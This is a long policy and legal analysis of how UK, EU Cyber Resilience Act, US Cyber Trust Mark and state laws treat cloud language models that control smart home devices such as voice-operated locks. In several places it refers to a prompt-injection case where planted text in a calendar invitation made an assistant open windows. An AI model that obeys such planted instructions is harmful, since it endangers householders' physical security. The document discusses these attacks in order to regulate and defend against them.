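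Clear rules are also fairer when the fines are so large. A rule requiring an assistant to "resist manipulation" would need a test and a pass mark, and regulators could punish companies for a weakness that nobody knows how to remove.

Critics object that Britain adopted only three of the standard's 13 headings. According to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure*, the consumer group Which? wanted the law to cover online marketplaces and to set minimum support periods for different types of product. At present a manufacturer can comply by publishing a very short support period. The survey also suggests that the list may be hard to check, since the researchers often couldn't tell whether a company had published an update period.

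The case for checkable rules is convincing, but it doesn't justify leaving out the model entirely. The law could ban speakers from unlocking doors by voice with their factory settings, and an inspector could test this almost as easily as trying a default password. Such a rule would limit the damage when the model fails, though it wouldn't measure how well the model resists planted text.

### Reviews and possible changes

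Ministers could extend the requirements to cloud models without a new Act. The 2022 Act lets them set requirements for software used to provide a service through a connected product, even if the software runs elsewhere or comes from another company. Both Houses of Parliament would have to approve the new regulations. The duty would still fall on the businesses that make, import or sell the device. Ministers could therefore require a speaker maker to choose or configure its assistant more carefully, but they couldn't use this power to regulate a company that only supplies the model.

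So far, the amendments have exempted vehicles and recognised the foreign labels. When Narayan presented the change on labels in November 2025, he listed voice assistants among everyday connected products but did not discuss AI.

The culture department, which is now responsible for cyber security policy, was carrying out an interim review of the Act in the summer of 2026. TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026) advertised an industry meeting with officials on 14 August to discuss past engagement with the government, implementation, effects on businesses and consumers, and the response to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. AI was not a separate topic, though it could have come up under the last one. The Regulations require a published review by April 2029.

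Other parts of government are paying more attention to AI in products. Mayer Brown's *UK Government Launches Consultation to Overhaul Existing Product Safety Regime* (2026) reports that a consultation opened in March 2026 proposed replacing Britain's general product safety rules and regulating AI-enabled products. SCL's *UK government calls for evidence over toy safety reforms* reports that the government is also reviewing the risks of connected and AI-enabled toys.

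A broader change could follow from the October 2026 budget, in which the government promised to consult in 2027 on insecure technology and on who should be liable for cyber breaches. In *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, Martin (2026) says that expanding the 2022 Act is one of the likely options, and reports that officials will probably want any new rules to be compatible with the EU's.

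## Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act cover the language model?

The EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers more of what runs in data centres than Britain's rules do. It treats a language model in the cloud as part of a device if the device's manufacturer developed the model, or had it developed, and the device needs it for one of its functions. The manufacturer must then secure the model along with the hardware. A manufacturer that only licenses a model has lighter duties. It must check the supplier and design the device to cope with the model's failures. The supplier may have no duties under the Act.

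### Which products the Act covers, and from when

Article 2 applies the Act to products with digital elements that a business supplies on the EU market, for money or free of charge, if their intended or reasonably foreseeable use includes a data connection to a device or network. The connection can be indirect, so the Act covers a lamp that only communicates with a hub. Article 3 defines such a product as hardware or software together with its remote data processing. The Act excludes cars, medical devices and a few other products that have their own security rules, but unlike British law, it does not exempt laptops and desktop computers.

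Under the Act, software can be a product in its own right. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) list mobile apps and downloadable programs as examples, and exclude standalone cloud services unless they count as a product's remote data processing.

The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024 but applies in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, including those that affect products they sold earlier. Their other duties start on 11 December 2027. For hardware, that date applies to each unit, not to the product line. A speaker designed in 2025 must comply if it first goes on the market in 2028. An identical speaker that went on the market in November 2027 is exempt from everything but reporting, unless someone later substantially modifies it.

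### The rules for wireless devices that apply now

Until December 2027, the main EU security rules for household devices come from the Radio Equipment Directive, a 2014 law on products that use radio, including Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. A 2022 Commission regulation activated three cybersecurity requirements, which have applied since 1 August 2025 to radio equipment that can communicate over the internet, directly or through another device. The equipment must not harm the network or misuse its resources. Equipment that handles personal data must have safeguards for that data, and equipment that lets people transfer money must have features that protect against fraud. The three-part standard EN 18031 provides the engineering detail.

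A device must do more to meet these requirements than to meet the three British ones, but a model in a data centre is not radio equipment, and the directive has no equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act's provision for remote data processing. A Wi-Fi lock on sale today must meet the rules in all four arrangements, but they do not cover the cloud model that sends it commands. A model that ran on a speaker's chip would be part of the equipment. The Cyber Resilience Act is due to replace these rules in December 2027.

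### Three tests for the cloud part of a product

The Commission approved guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026 that explains, among other things, remote data processing. Formal adoption must wait until the text is available in all EU languages, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's independent guide, *European Commission guidance on the CRA*. The guidance isn't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the national bodies that check products will probably follow it.

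*The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), an analysis by the security company SCHUTZWERK, lists three conditions that must all hold: the processing happens at a distance, the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer designed and developed the software or took responsibility for its development. The European Commission's March consultation draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), contains the same conditions and explains them in detail.

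Processing typically happens at a distance when it takes place outside the user's own environment, usually in a data centre. It does not matter whether the manufacturer owns or rents the servers. A model running on a small computer in the user's home would not meet this condition, though the Act might still cover it as installed software.

Any function of the product will satisfy the second condition. A month before the draft appeared, DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act the fine line between SaaS and digital products* (2026) described the test in terms of a product's "core functions", but the Commission chose a wider reading and gave sending commands to a device as an example. It also said that if people can switch a light bulb by app or by hand, the cloud software is still part of the product, because the app depends on remote processing. The same should be true of a lock that opens by voice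 and by key. Analysing usage data purely for statistics doesn't count, because the product works just as well without it.

The Commission reads the condition about development more narrowly. If a contractor writes the software, it must do so solely for the manufacturer and to the manufacturer's specifications, and the manufacturer must own the result. Licensing an existing service doesn't qualify, even if the service is slightly modified. Who operates the software is not decisive.

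The European Commission works through five cases, none of which involves a voice assistant. The closest is an industrial robot that sends camera images to its manufacturer's cloud service, which locates a part and sends back commands to pick it up. The Commission treats that service as part of the robot. A language model that turns a sentence into a command for a lock performs much the same function, but with words instead of images.

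A manufacturer could still object that a language model is not software under the Act, which defines software as computer code. A model consists largely of weights, which are numbers set during training and arguably just data. But the weights do nothing without the code that runs them. EU legislators also wrote in the preamble that manufacturers should secure products "in their entirety", wherever the processing happens, so a court seems unlikely to separate the two. The European Commission may address AI more directly in guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act fits with the EU's AI Act. In June it was aiming to adopt that guidance by the end of the year, according to the minutes of its *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity* (2026).

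### Rented servers, platforms and finished services

Few device makers own a data centre, so most of them buy some kind of cloud service. The more complete the service is, the less of it belongs to the product:

| What the manufacturer buys | Part of the product | Outside the product | Example with a language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure: servers and storage | The software the manufacturer runs on them | The supplier's hardware and the software that manages it | A company's own model on rented processors |
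| Platform: a ready-made environment for running programs | The manufacturer's program | The platform | A lock maker's Alexa add-on on Amazon's cloud |
| Finished service: a complete application with a few settings | Nothing in the service | The whole service | A commercial model that a lock maker reaches over the internet |

The software in the second column must also meet the other two conditions.

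The manufacturer treats anything external that the product relies on, such as a finished service, much like a component from another company. It assesses the risks, builds protections into the product and carries out due diligence on the supplier. Evidence can include a recognised security certificate or proof that the supplier meets its duties under NIS2, an EU law on the security of important organisations, including cloud providers. The Commission also suggests writing security guarantees into the contract, such as a promise to handle vulnerabilities. Sonos may be able to negotiate such terms with Amazon, but a start-up that pays for a model by credit card probably can't.

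A device maker that licenses a model usually writes some software around it, including the instructions it gives the model, the list of functions the model can call, and the code that checks a command before passing it on. If this software runs in the cloud, it seems to meet all three conditions, so it is part of the product even though the model is not. This matters because many practical defences against manipulation are in this software. After the calendar attack, for example, Google added confirmations before sensitive actions.

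### One smart lock in four arrangements

Suppose a company sells a front-door lock in the EU in 2028 that opens with a key, a phone app or a spoken request.

If the company built the language model itself, the model is probably part of the lock, because it runs in a data centre and the lock can't respond to speech without it. The company must then include the model in its risk assessment and make sure it meets the Act's security requirements. The company could argue that only the software that receives the recording belongs to the lock, and that the model is like the bank's ledger in the Commission's example of a banking app. In that example, the software that communicates directly with the app is part of the product but the ledger isn't, even though the bank hosts both. The robot example makes this argument hard to sustain, because the service that worked out the robot's commands was part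 of the robot.

A lock maker that licenses a model has bought a finished service. Its due diligence should include asking how well the model resists planted instructions, and the lock has to remain secure if the model fails. The Commission's examples of protections within a product include cryptographic authentication of remote commands and alerts for abnormal behaviour. Authentication wouldn't stop a manipulated model, because its commands would pass the check, but the lock could require a PIN or send an alert when it opens at an unusual hour. The model's developer isn't the lock's manufacturer. NIS2 may apply to the developer as a cloud provider, but that law covers the security of the provider's own services, not how the model operates a customer's lock.

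A cross-brand assistant such as Alexa is a separate product with its own manufacturer. The lock maker is responsible for the lock, its app, its cloud software and the add-on that receives Amazon's directives. Amazon is responsible for the Echo speaker and the parts of Alexa it developed. Amazon's own Nova models would be part of the Echo, whereas Anthropic's Claude would be closer to a component, even though Amazon hosts it. The model's legal status could change from one request to the next, as under the British update rule, but Amazon would have to make the speaker secure either way.

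The lock maker's duties regarding Alexa are less clear. If the maker advertises voice control as a function of the lock, the lock needs Alexa to perform an advertised function, which suggests that the maker should treat Alexa like a component and carry out due diligence on Amazon. The Commission's example of a mobile network suggests the opposite. A phone's function is to connect correctly to a network, and the phone maker doesn't have to carry out due diligence on the network operator, because none of the network's software is integrated into the phone. A lock maker could similarly argue that its product's function is to obey valid commands from Alexa. In either case, it has to consider harmful commands in its risk assessment. EU legislators noted in the preamble that an attack can spread through several products before it reaches its target, as it would if a calendar invitation opened a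 door through a speaker.

In the fourth arrangement, the householder links a general chatbot to the lock. They aren't a manufacturer, because they aren't supplying anything to the market. Whether the chatbot is a product depends on how they access it. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance* explains that an app the user downloads and installs is a product, while a web application used only through a browser is not, unless it supports the functionality of another product. Browser extensions count as products, but progressive web apps, which are websites that behave like apps, generally don't.

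The model's status therefore depends on whether the householder types the request into an installed app or a website. If the same company developed the app and the model, the model meets all three conditions and is part of the app. A model used through a website is a service outside the Act. The March draft had made this distinction less clear by mentioning "download or remote access" in its discussion of how software reaches the market. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the final position requires that users can operate the software on their side.

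The gap may be small in practice for the big chatbot companies, because the same model usually serves both the website and the app, so improving its resistance for one improves it for the other. The gap is wider when Home Assistant calls a model directly over the internet, because this bypasses any checks built into the chatbot company's app.

### Models that the manufacturer hosts or fine-tunes

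Some developers publish "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. The lock maker could put one on rented servers. The European Commission's draft excludes existing products that a manufacturer merely licenses, but it also says that an application the manufacturer "created or acquired" and runs on a rented platform may be part of the product. When a manufacturer installs somebody else's operating system on rented servers, the draft calls for due diligence on that system.

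The most coherent reading is that the whole voice service is part of the lock, and the downloaded model is a third-party component inside it. The lock maker would have to show that the whole service meets the Act's requirements. The maker also has the model's weights, so unlike a company that pays for access to a finished service, it can retrain the model, test it as often as it likes and decide when to replace it.

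If the lock maker fine-tunes the model, meaning it trains the model further on new examples, that strengthens the case for treating the model as the lock maker's own. The draft doesn't set a threshold for how much adaptation is enough. The amount of extra training would be a poor measure, since even a short round can change how a model responds to a planted instruction. But if the model's developer does the fine-tuning and keeps ownership, the lock maker is still licensing a service, even if the developer used the lock maker's data.

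If the model runs on a hub that comes with the lock, the tests for remote processing do not apply. The model is a component of the product, and the manufacturer must make sure that it doesn't stop the product from complying.

### Free software for home hubs

The Act covers free and open-source software only when somebody supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. To qualify as open source, the code must be public and the licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute it. Charging for the software makes the supply commercial, and so does using it to sell other services. Accepting donations normally doesn't make the supply commercial, unless the publisher in practice reserves things like security updates for donors. Software from a non-profit organisation is also exempt if the organisation spends everything it earns after costs on its non-profit aims.

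Home Assistant belongs to the Open Home Foundation, a non-profit, so the free program is probably exempt if the foundation's finances meet that condition. The foundation could still be an "open-source software steward", an organisation that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. Stewards need a cybersecurity policy and must cooperate with the authorities. A steward that employs developers has to report more than one that only manages the project's name and events. Stewards can't put the CE mark on the software, and the Act exempts them from fines.

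A company that sells a ready-made hub with Home Assistant installed is the manufacturer of the whole hub. Orrick says the company isn't responsible for whether each free component complies on its own, but the hub as a whole, including those components, must comply. A company that published its own free hub software and charged for remote access would probably also be supplying the software commercially. The Commission reached that conclusion about a free VPN program whose publisher sells access to extra servers.

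A household that installs the free program on an old computer and connects it to a commercial model therefore has the least protection. The lock has a manufacturer with full duties, but the hub software has at most a steward, and nobody has to assess the risks of the combination. The legislators did not want to discourage people who develop free software, and it is hard to see how they could have covered this setup without placing duties on volunteers or the householder.

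### Is a general chatbot a smart home assistant?

The Act has stricter assessment procedures for "important" products. Implementing Regulation 2025/2392 describes the categories, and number 16 is "smart home general purpose virtual assistants". These products process spoken or written requests in natural language and use them to give access to other services or control connected devices in the home. A smart speaker with a built-in assistant is an example, but an assistant sold as software can also qualify.

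A chatbot app that can switch lamps on and off fits much of this description. However, a product's category depends on its single core functionality, which the European Commission explains as the main features without which the product could not meet its intended purpose. People mostly install a general chatbot to write, look things up or program, and it would still serve that purpose if it could not switch lamps. The Commission also excludes products that substantially exceed a category. In its example, security software that collects and analyses data about incidents and also responds to them falls outside the category for software that only collects and analyses the data. By this reasoning, a general chatbot is probably an ordinary product, which its maker can assess without an outside body.

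It is not entirely clear whether the category excludes general chatbots. Its name includes "general purpose", so a product can't fall outside it just because it has a wide range of abilities. Otherwise Amazon could argue that Alexa+ is exempt because it also completes tasks on websites. General chatbots also increasingly give access to other services, so only the words "smart home" separate them from home assistants.

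Advertising could decide borderline cases, because the Commission looks at promotional material and instructions as well as technical documents. A manufacturer may not understate a function to avoid the stricter procedures. Google could hardly describe Gemini for Home on a speaker as anything but a home assistant. The Gemini phone app is more likely to be an ordinary product, although that app opened the windows in the calendar experiment.

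A product's category affects how its manufacturer proves compliance, not which security requirements apply. Smart door locks have their own important category, with or without an assistant. A heater with a built-in voice assistant remains an ordinary product as long as its core functionality is heating the room.

### What the manufacturer has to do about the model

Annex I of the Act requires an appropriate level of security based on the risks, and then lists more specific properties. These are the most relevant to a model that can operate devices:

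- **Secure default settings.** Unlocking by voice could be off until the householder turns it on, as it already is with Alexa.
- **Control of access.** The product must protect against unauthorised access, for example by checking who is giving a command.
- **Integrity of commands.** The product must protect data, commands and settings against manipulation that the user hasn't authorised.
- **A limited attack surface.** An assistant that can open windows might not need to read invitations from strangers in the same session.
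- **Limited damage.** If an attack succeeds, the design should reduce its effects, for instance by blocking further commands to locks and windows until the user confirms them.
- **Records of activity.** A log could help the manufacturer find out what led the model to issue a command, though users must be able to opt out of this recording.

The requirement on commands comes closest to describing prompt injection. It depends on what the user authorised, and in the calendar attack the user had not authorised anyone to open the window. A manufacturer might argue that the requirement only covers tampering with an existing command, whereas the model in that attack produced a new one. Including new commands fits the Act's purpose better, since the householder is equally exposed either way.

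The guidance partly defines how much of this risk a manufacturer may leave in a product. A company can't justify leaving a risk by citing its own risk tolerance, its commercial strategy or the cost of a fix. If no available measure deals with a risk adequately, the company may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. A warning in the manual can't make up for a poor design. A company that can't make its assistant reliable enough to unlock doors might therefore have to require a PIN or drop the feature. This is considerably stricter than the British regime, but the guidance doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate.

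The Act bars the sale of products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and the Commission also explains when a manufacturer "knows" of one. A listing in a public database is enough, as is a private report from a researcher or prominent coverage in reliable media. The calendar attack met the last two criteria. But the manufacturer can weigh how severe and exploitable the vulnerability is, and what effect it could have, before deciding whether the product is secure enough to sell. So although all language models are susceptible to manipulation, this is unlikely to keep every model-controlled device off the market.

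### Penalties

National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act. The largest fines, for breaches of Annex I or of the manufacturer's main duties, including reporting, can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Most other breaches, such as using the wrong assessment procedure, carry a maximum fine of €10 million or 2%. The maximum for giving the authorities incorrect or misleading information is €5 million or 1%.

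For a company as large as Amazon or Google, the EU's maximum fine of 2.5% is lower than Britain's 4%, but it applies to a much longer list of requirements. The fines apply only from 11 December 2027, so a manufacturer that fails to make a required report before then is breaking the Act but isn't yet subject to its fines. A member state that thinks the Act covers too little of the model can't simply add its own rules, because the Act bars further national cybersecurity requirements on the sale of these products in the areas it covers.

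### Industry's objections to the remote-processing test

Technology companies worried that the Act would cover too much of their cloud systems. In *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025), the trade association DIGITALEUROPE argued that a cloud service should be in scope only if the product's functions depend on it and the manufacturer, or someone acting on the manufacturer's behalf, designed, developed and applied it. The association pointed out that when a mobile app delivers a company's core business, most of the company's systems exist directly or indirectly to make the app work. A literal reading of the Act's definition of remote data processing could make nearly all of those systems part of the app.

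The Commission accepted much of this. It excluded the bank's ledger, the underlying hardware and internal systems such as payroll, and it suggested that companies could separate their systems to make the boundary clearer. It didn't limit the test to core functions. In *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance*, the Cybersecurity Coalition welcomed the result and credited the Commission with addressing several concerns the industry group had raised in April.

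The worry about overreach is partly justified for language models. Google uses Gemini models for email and search as well as speakers, so if a model is part of a speaker, a law on speakers affects a system that mostly does other things. Engineers who retrain the model to write better code would have to consider whether it might now be easier to trick into opening a window. That seems a reasonable requirement, since resistance to planted instructions varied so much between models in the Gray Swan contest. The Act doesn't require Google to secure its entire data centre because of the speaker.

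The more serious problem is that the test depends on who developed the model rather than what the model can do. Two identical locks could use the same model but have different legal boundaries because one maker built the model and the other licenses it. A lock maker can reduce its duties by licensing a model instead of building one, while the company best placed to fix the model has duties under the Act only if it sells a product that contains it. The Commission could reply that the lock maker must still sell a secure lock, and must give up voice control if it can't make it safe. But the lock maker can judge whether voice control is safe only if it knows how the model behaves under attack, and the Act doesn't require a company that only supplies the model as a service to tell it.

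## Do US security labels and state laws cover the language model?

No US federal law requires ordinary household devices to meet a security standard. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has designed a voluntary label called the Cyber Trust Mark, but no product carries it yet. California and Oregon require connected devices to have reasonable security features, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices.

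The label would cover a cloud-hosted language model if the device maker controls it. The state laws apply to the device, though they may require the device to refuse some commands from a manipulated model. The rule that the FTC enforces is the only one of these that applies directly to a company that supplies just the model.

### How the Cyber Trust Mark would work

The FCC order *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024) created the labelling programme. The programme covers wireless consumer products that can connect to the internet and have at least one sensor or actuator, so smart speakers, locks, heaters and cameras qualify. It excludes wired devices, cars, medical devices, personal computers, smartphones, routers and equipment from companies on certain national security lists.

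A manufacturer that wants the label has an accredited laboratory test the product, then applies to a "label administrator", a private body that the FCC authorises to grant the label. Some commenters on the plan wanted the label to be compulsory. The FCC accepted that a voluntary label might have less impact at first, but thought it could start sooner and that manufacturers would join in response to demand from shoppers.

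As the law firm Pillsbury explains, the criteria come from a September 2022 report by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST IR 8425. It describes results and leaves the methods to the manufacturer. A product should be identifiable, let its user change the settings, protect data, restrict access to its interfaces, accept secure updates and help detect security incidents. The manufacturer should document the product, receive vulnerability reports, and tell customers about problems and how to use the product securely.

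None of these criteria is specific to language models. The access criterion, which sounds the most relevant, may not stop an assistant that follows planted text, because the assistant already has permission to operate the lock. The criterion on detecting incidents may be more useful if the product can recognise an unusual command.

The FCC knew about attacks on voice control. Its order cites a comment from the consumer organisation Consumer Reports that electromagnetic interference can imitate sounds and activate a smart speaker. Another comment described commands played at frequencies most adults can't hear. Both attacks exploit the microphone, whereas the calendar attack on Gemini exploited the model, so a test for one kind of attack could easily miss the other.

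### When the label would cover a cloud model

Consumer Reports (2023) argued that a connected product has to include its cloud infrastructure as well as the physical device. The FCC largely agreed, and its rules, published in eCFR's *Internet Transparency for Consumers*, define an IoT product as the device plus any components "necessary to use the IoT device beyond basic operational features". The main types of component are hubs and similar network hardware, companion apps, and "backends", such as a cloud service that processes data from the device. A lock's basic job is to lock and unlock, so cloud software that adds voice control should count as part of the product.

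The definition then excludes outside companies' components that are "outside the manufacturer's control". The order took this wording from a letter by the Consumer Technology Association, a trade body. The rules don't define control, and much depends on it:

| Arrangement | Would the label cover the model? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own model | Probably | The manufacturer runs the model as a backend and controls it |
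| Licensed model | Probably not, if it is a finished service | The manufacturer can choose the service but can't change the model |
| Cross-brand assistant | Not as part of the lock, but probably as part of the assistant company's own speaker | The lock maker controls only its own side of the connection |
| User-connected model | No | The householder chose the model, and a chatbot is not an IoT device |

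Licensed models are the hardest case. A speaker maker controls whether Alexa+ is in its product, but Amazon decides which model answers and when to replace it. The FCC approvingly quoted the same trade body's proposal to test the components "provided by the manufacturer", which suggests a narrow reading of what the label covers. A maker that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented servers controls that model, so the label should cover it. The answer is less clear under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, where the test depends on who developed the software.

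A test based on control can have the side effect of placing more requirements on companies that take more care. Suppose one speaker maker negotiates the right to check and reject each new version of its supplier's model, while a competitor accepts every version. The first company has more control, so it may have to include the model in its application for the label, but the competitor can leave it out.

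When a lock works with another company's assistant, the lock maker's product includes the "data communications links" to outside components. A laboratory could therefore check that the lock maker's add-on authenticates commands from Alexa, but not how Alexa decides to send them. Amazon could apply for a label for the Echo, with its own models as part of the backend. However, if a component also supports other IoT products through separate features, the manufacturer may exclude those features from the product after a risk assessment. Amazon might argue for excluding the part of Alexa that operates other companies' locks. If an administrator agreed, neither the lock's label nor the speaker's would cover the decision to unlock the door. A sound risk assessment ought to prevent that, because unlocking doors is among the speaker's most dangerous functions.

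In the fourth arrangement, even a ready-made hub running Home Assistant might not qualify. The programme excludes hubs that connect only by cable, and hubs without a sensor or actuator, unless the maker sells them as part of a larger product.

### What a buyer would learn

The label is binary: a product either has it or doesn't. It consists of the mark and a QR code that leads to an online registry. For each product, the registry must give:

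- the names of the product and its manufacturer
- the date and current status of the authorisation
- the administrator that granted it and the laboratory that did the tests
- how to change the default password, or a statement that the user can't
- how to set the device up securely
- whether security updates are automatic, and how to get them if not
- the date until which the manufacturer promises to look for critical vulnerabilities and fix them, or a statement that the device is unsupported
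- whether the manufacturer keeps a list of the product's hardware or software components

A buyer could not learn from this list that a language model controls the device, who supplies the model or when it last changed. The last item comes closest, but the manufacturer only has to disclose whether a list of components exists, not what is on it. The setup instructions could explain how to turn off unlocking by voice. The FCC's public safety bureau can add items to the registry, so it could require the name of the model's supplier without rewriting the programme.

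One FCC commissioner wrote in a personal statement about the mark that buyers could be confident that the whole product, including its backend and app, met the baseline. That could be misleading for a speaker with a licensed language model, because a laboratory might never have tested the model that interprets every request. The buyer could not tell from the registry whether it had been tested.

The application is stricter than the registry. A manufacturer must declare under penalty of perjury that it has taken "every reasonable measure to create a securable product" and will promptly fix critical vulnerabilities until the support period ends. It must also promise not to disclaim those commitments elsewhere, for example in its terms of service. If Google obtained the label for a speaker, and Gemini counted as part of the speaker, a flaw that let a planted message open a window might well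 be a critical vulnerability that Google had promised to fix.

### Why no product carries the mark yet

The FCC adopted its order in March 2024. That December it chose UL Solutions, an American testing company, as lead administrator, to recommend standards and tests and coordinate the other administrators. In June 2025, UL submitted recommendations on the technical requirements and the label's design, according to Covington's *FCC Opens Application Window for New Cyber Trust Mark Program Lead Administrator* (2026).

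In the same month, the FCC opened an inquiry into UL's links to China and paused the programme. *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the agency was concerned about UL's testing sites in China and its joint venture with a Chinese firm. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, said an administrator had to be "pretty clean" in this respect. Anna Gomez, the only Democratic commissioner, thought the FCC could easily have dealt with the risk without a pause. UL withdrew on 19 December 2025.

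On 13 April 2026 the FCC replaced UL with ioXt Alliance, a US non-profit that certifies connected products. The agency was still reviewing UL's proposals at the time, according to its *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026). In August the FCC conditionally approved two more label administrators. They can't grant the label until they meet further requirements, including accreditation specific to the programme, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026).

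The programme resumed on 27 October, when the FCC asked for comments on how to run it. Commissioner Olivia Trusty now leads the rollout and hopes that labelled products will reach shoppers within a year (DiMolfetta, 2026, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*). The FCC has yet to settle the security controls or the methods for testing them, according to the law firm Wiley in *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*.

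Comments on the FCC's proposed Cyber Trust Mark rules are open until 23 December 2026. *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* (Geller, 2026) lists the topics as the label's design, the registry, renewal, checks after sale, complaints, and what to do about non-compliant products or administrators that leave. AI isn't among them. But the tests don't exist yet and no manufacturer has had a product certified, so the FCC could still include the assistant in the tests at little cost to manufacturers.

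### "Reasonable" security in California and Oregon

California passed its connected-device law, Senate Bill 327, in 2018, and Oregon passed House Bill 2395 in 2019. Both took effect on 1 January 2020. California's law applies to any physical object that can connect to the internet, directly or indirectly, and has an internet or Bluetooth address. Oregon's covers only devices that people use mainly for personal, family or household purposes.

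The California law requires the manufacturer to equip the device with one or more reasonable security features. These features must suit the device's nature and function and the information it handles, and be designed to protect the device and its information from unauthorised access, use or modification, among other things. Oregon imposes a similar duty.

A language model in a data centre isn't a physical object, so neither law regulates it directly. Their wording about unauthorised use may still matter, because when a planted instruction makes an assistant unlock a door, someone has used the lock without the owner's permission. A court could then ask whether a reasonable lock would have required a PIN. It couldn't ask this under Britain's three requirements, which are specific and don't cover how a lock responds to a valid command.

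The manufacturer's best defence is probably the password provision in California's law. If people can log in to a device from outside the home network, the provision treats a unique factory password, or a forced password change at first use, as a reasonable security feature. Many manufacturers would like to read this as their whole duty, but the provision is expressly subject to the law's general requirements, so a password might not be enough for a voice-controlled lock if it does nothing to prevent the most likely misuse. The manufacturers' reading is easier to follow and enforce, but the broader one better fits a law that requires security appropriate to the device's function.

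California's law also imposes no duty on a manufacturer for unaffiliated software that the user chooses to add to the device. This helps a lock maker whose customer connects a chatbot, although linking two accounts is not quite the same as adding software to a lock. It helps much less if a company sells a speaker with Alexa+ already installed.

Under a 2022 amendment, a manufacturer can comply with California's law by meeting the criteria of a labelling scheme that follows NIST's recommendations, passing an outside assessment and displaying the label. The Cyber Trust Mark would probably qualify. Wiley notes that the FCC declined to override state law or give labelled products a safe harbour, so this protection would come from California alone. The amendment could weaken the state's law for model-controlled devices, because a speaker maker could use the label to answer a claim that the speaker's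 security was unreasonable, even if the label's tests did not cover its licensed model.

Only government lawyers, such as the state's attorney general and district attorneys, can enforce the California law. Oregon treats a violation of its law as an unlawful trade practice. Liability law determines whether an injured householder can sue on other grounds.

### The FTC and security promises

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in almost every kind of business. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Neither test depends on who made the device, so the FTC could act against a speaker maker, an assistant provider or a company that only sells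 access to a model.

The FTC's case against Tapplock, a Canadian maker of smart padlocks, is an example. Tapplock advertised its locks as secure, but in 2018 researchers found that they could open one by unscrewing its back panel. They also found weaknesses that exposed users' accounts and let a stranger nearby unlock the padlock over Bluetooth. The FTC alleged that Tapplock had deceived customers about the locks and how carefully it protected their data. In the 2020 settlement, Tapplock paid no fine but agreed to set up a security programme and have an outside assessor examine it every two years.

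The FTC looked at the accounts as well as the metal lock, so it would have little reason to ignore a cloud-based assistant. If a company advertised that its assistant "only obeys you" after learning that calendar invitations could control it, the FTC would have a strong deception case. It would be harder to bring a case against a company that makes no promises, because the FTC would have to show that selling the assistant was unfair. The company would point to the convenience for millions of users and the absence of known attacks on homes outside research, though few householders could avoid an attack they had never heard of.

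These cases also leave the standard vague. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required "reasonable" data security without specifying what the company had to do. So an order about an assistant would need concrete terms, such as requiring a PIN before unlocking. The FTC could write such an order for one company after something had gone wrong, but setting a standard for all companies this way would be slow.

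### Singapore, Japan and Australia

None of these three countries' schemes for connected devices appears to set requirements for language models. Singapore has had a label with four levels since October 2020. The lowest level requires basics such as unique passwords and security updates, and at the highest an independent laboratory tries to break into the product. Since the scheme builds on the ETSI standard, an assessor may examine the device's connection to its cloud services. Testers at the highest level could in principle also test the product with planted instructions, but a buyer couldn't learn from the label whether they had.

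Japan's JC-STAR label, which is already in use, also has levels, and manufacturers can self-declare that they meet the lowest. In October, クラウド Watch's *バルテス、IoT製品向け「JC-STAR適合ラベル取得支援サービス」を提供開始* (2026) reported that Valtes, a software-testing company, had begun selling help with one-star applications. The service covers a product's specifications and how its maker has implemented them.

Australia's rules, mandatory since March 2026, closely follow Britain's, so they probably also cover only some cloud software. They don't require an assistant to resist manipulation either.

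### Do labels change what people buy?

Surveys show that people want the information. The FCC's order cites Consumer Reports research in which more than half of respondents didn't feel informed about the security of the data that connected devices collect, and many were unsure how long manufacturers would supply updates. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, told the FCC that such details are often in manuals inside the box, where buyers can't read them before paying.

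People who want security information may not act on it, so experiments that test their choices are better evidence. In one experiment, published in *PLOS ONE* in 2020, Shane Johnson and colleagues asked people to choose between devices that differed in price, functions and security label. Participants were more likely to pick a device with a label than one without, unless the label implied weak security. For two of the labels, they were willing to pay as much for security as for better functions.

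These choices were hypothetical, and people tend to spend more freely when the money isn't real. A shopper in a real store also weighs brands, reviews and discounts. Still, the results make it plausible that a label would shift some sales, which the FCC's voluntary approach relies on. They don't show whether buyers would respond to information about a language model, and a manufacturer can't earn a better label by choosing a model that is harder to manipulate, because the mark is only yes or no.

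### A label on a product that keeps changing

Under the FCC's rules, authorisation to use the label covers units "identical" to the sample that the laboratory tested, allowing for normal variation in mass production, and changes that the FCC permits. The rules don't specify whether replacing a cloud model is a permitted change. When Google moved Gemini for Home to a new model in May 2026, the speakers' behaviour changed although their hardware didn't. If such replacements aren't permitted, a speaker could lose its authorisation every few months, but permitting them may soon leave the label based on tests of a model that the speaker no longer uses.

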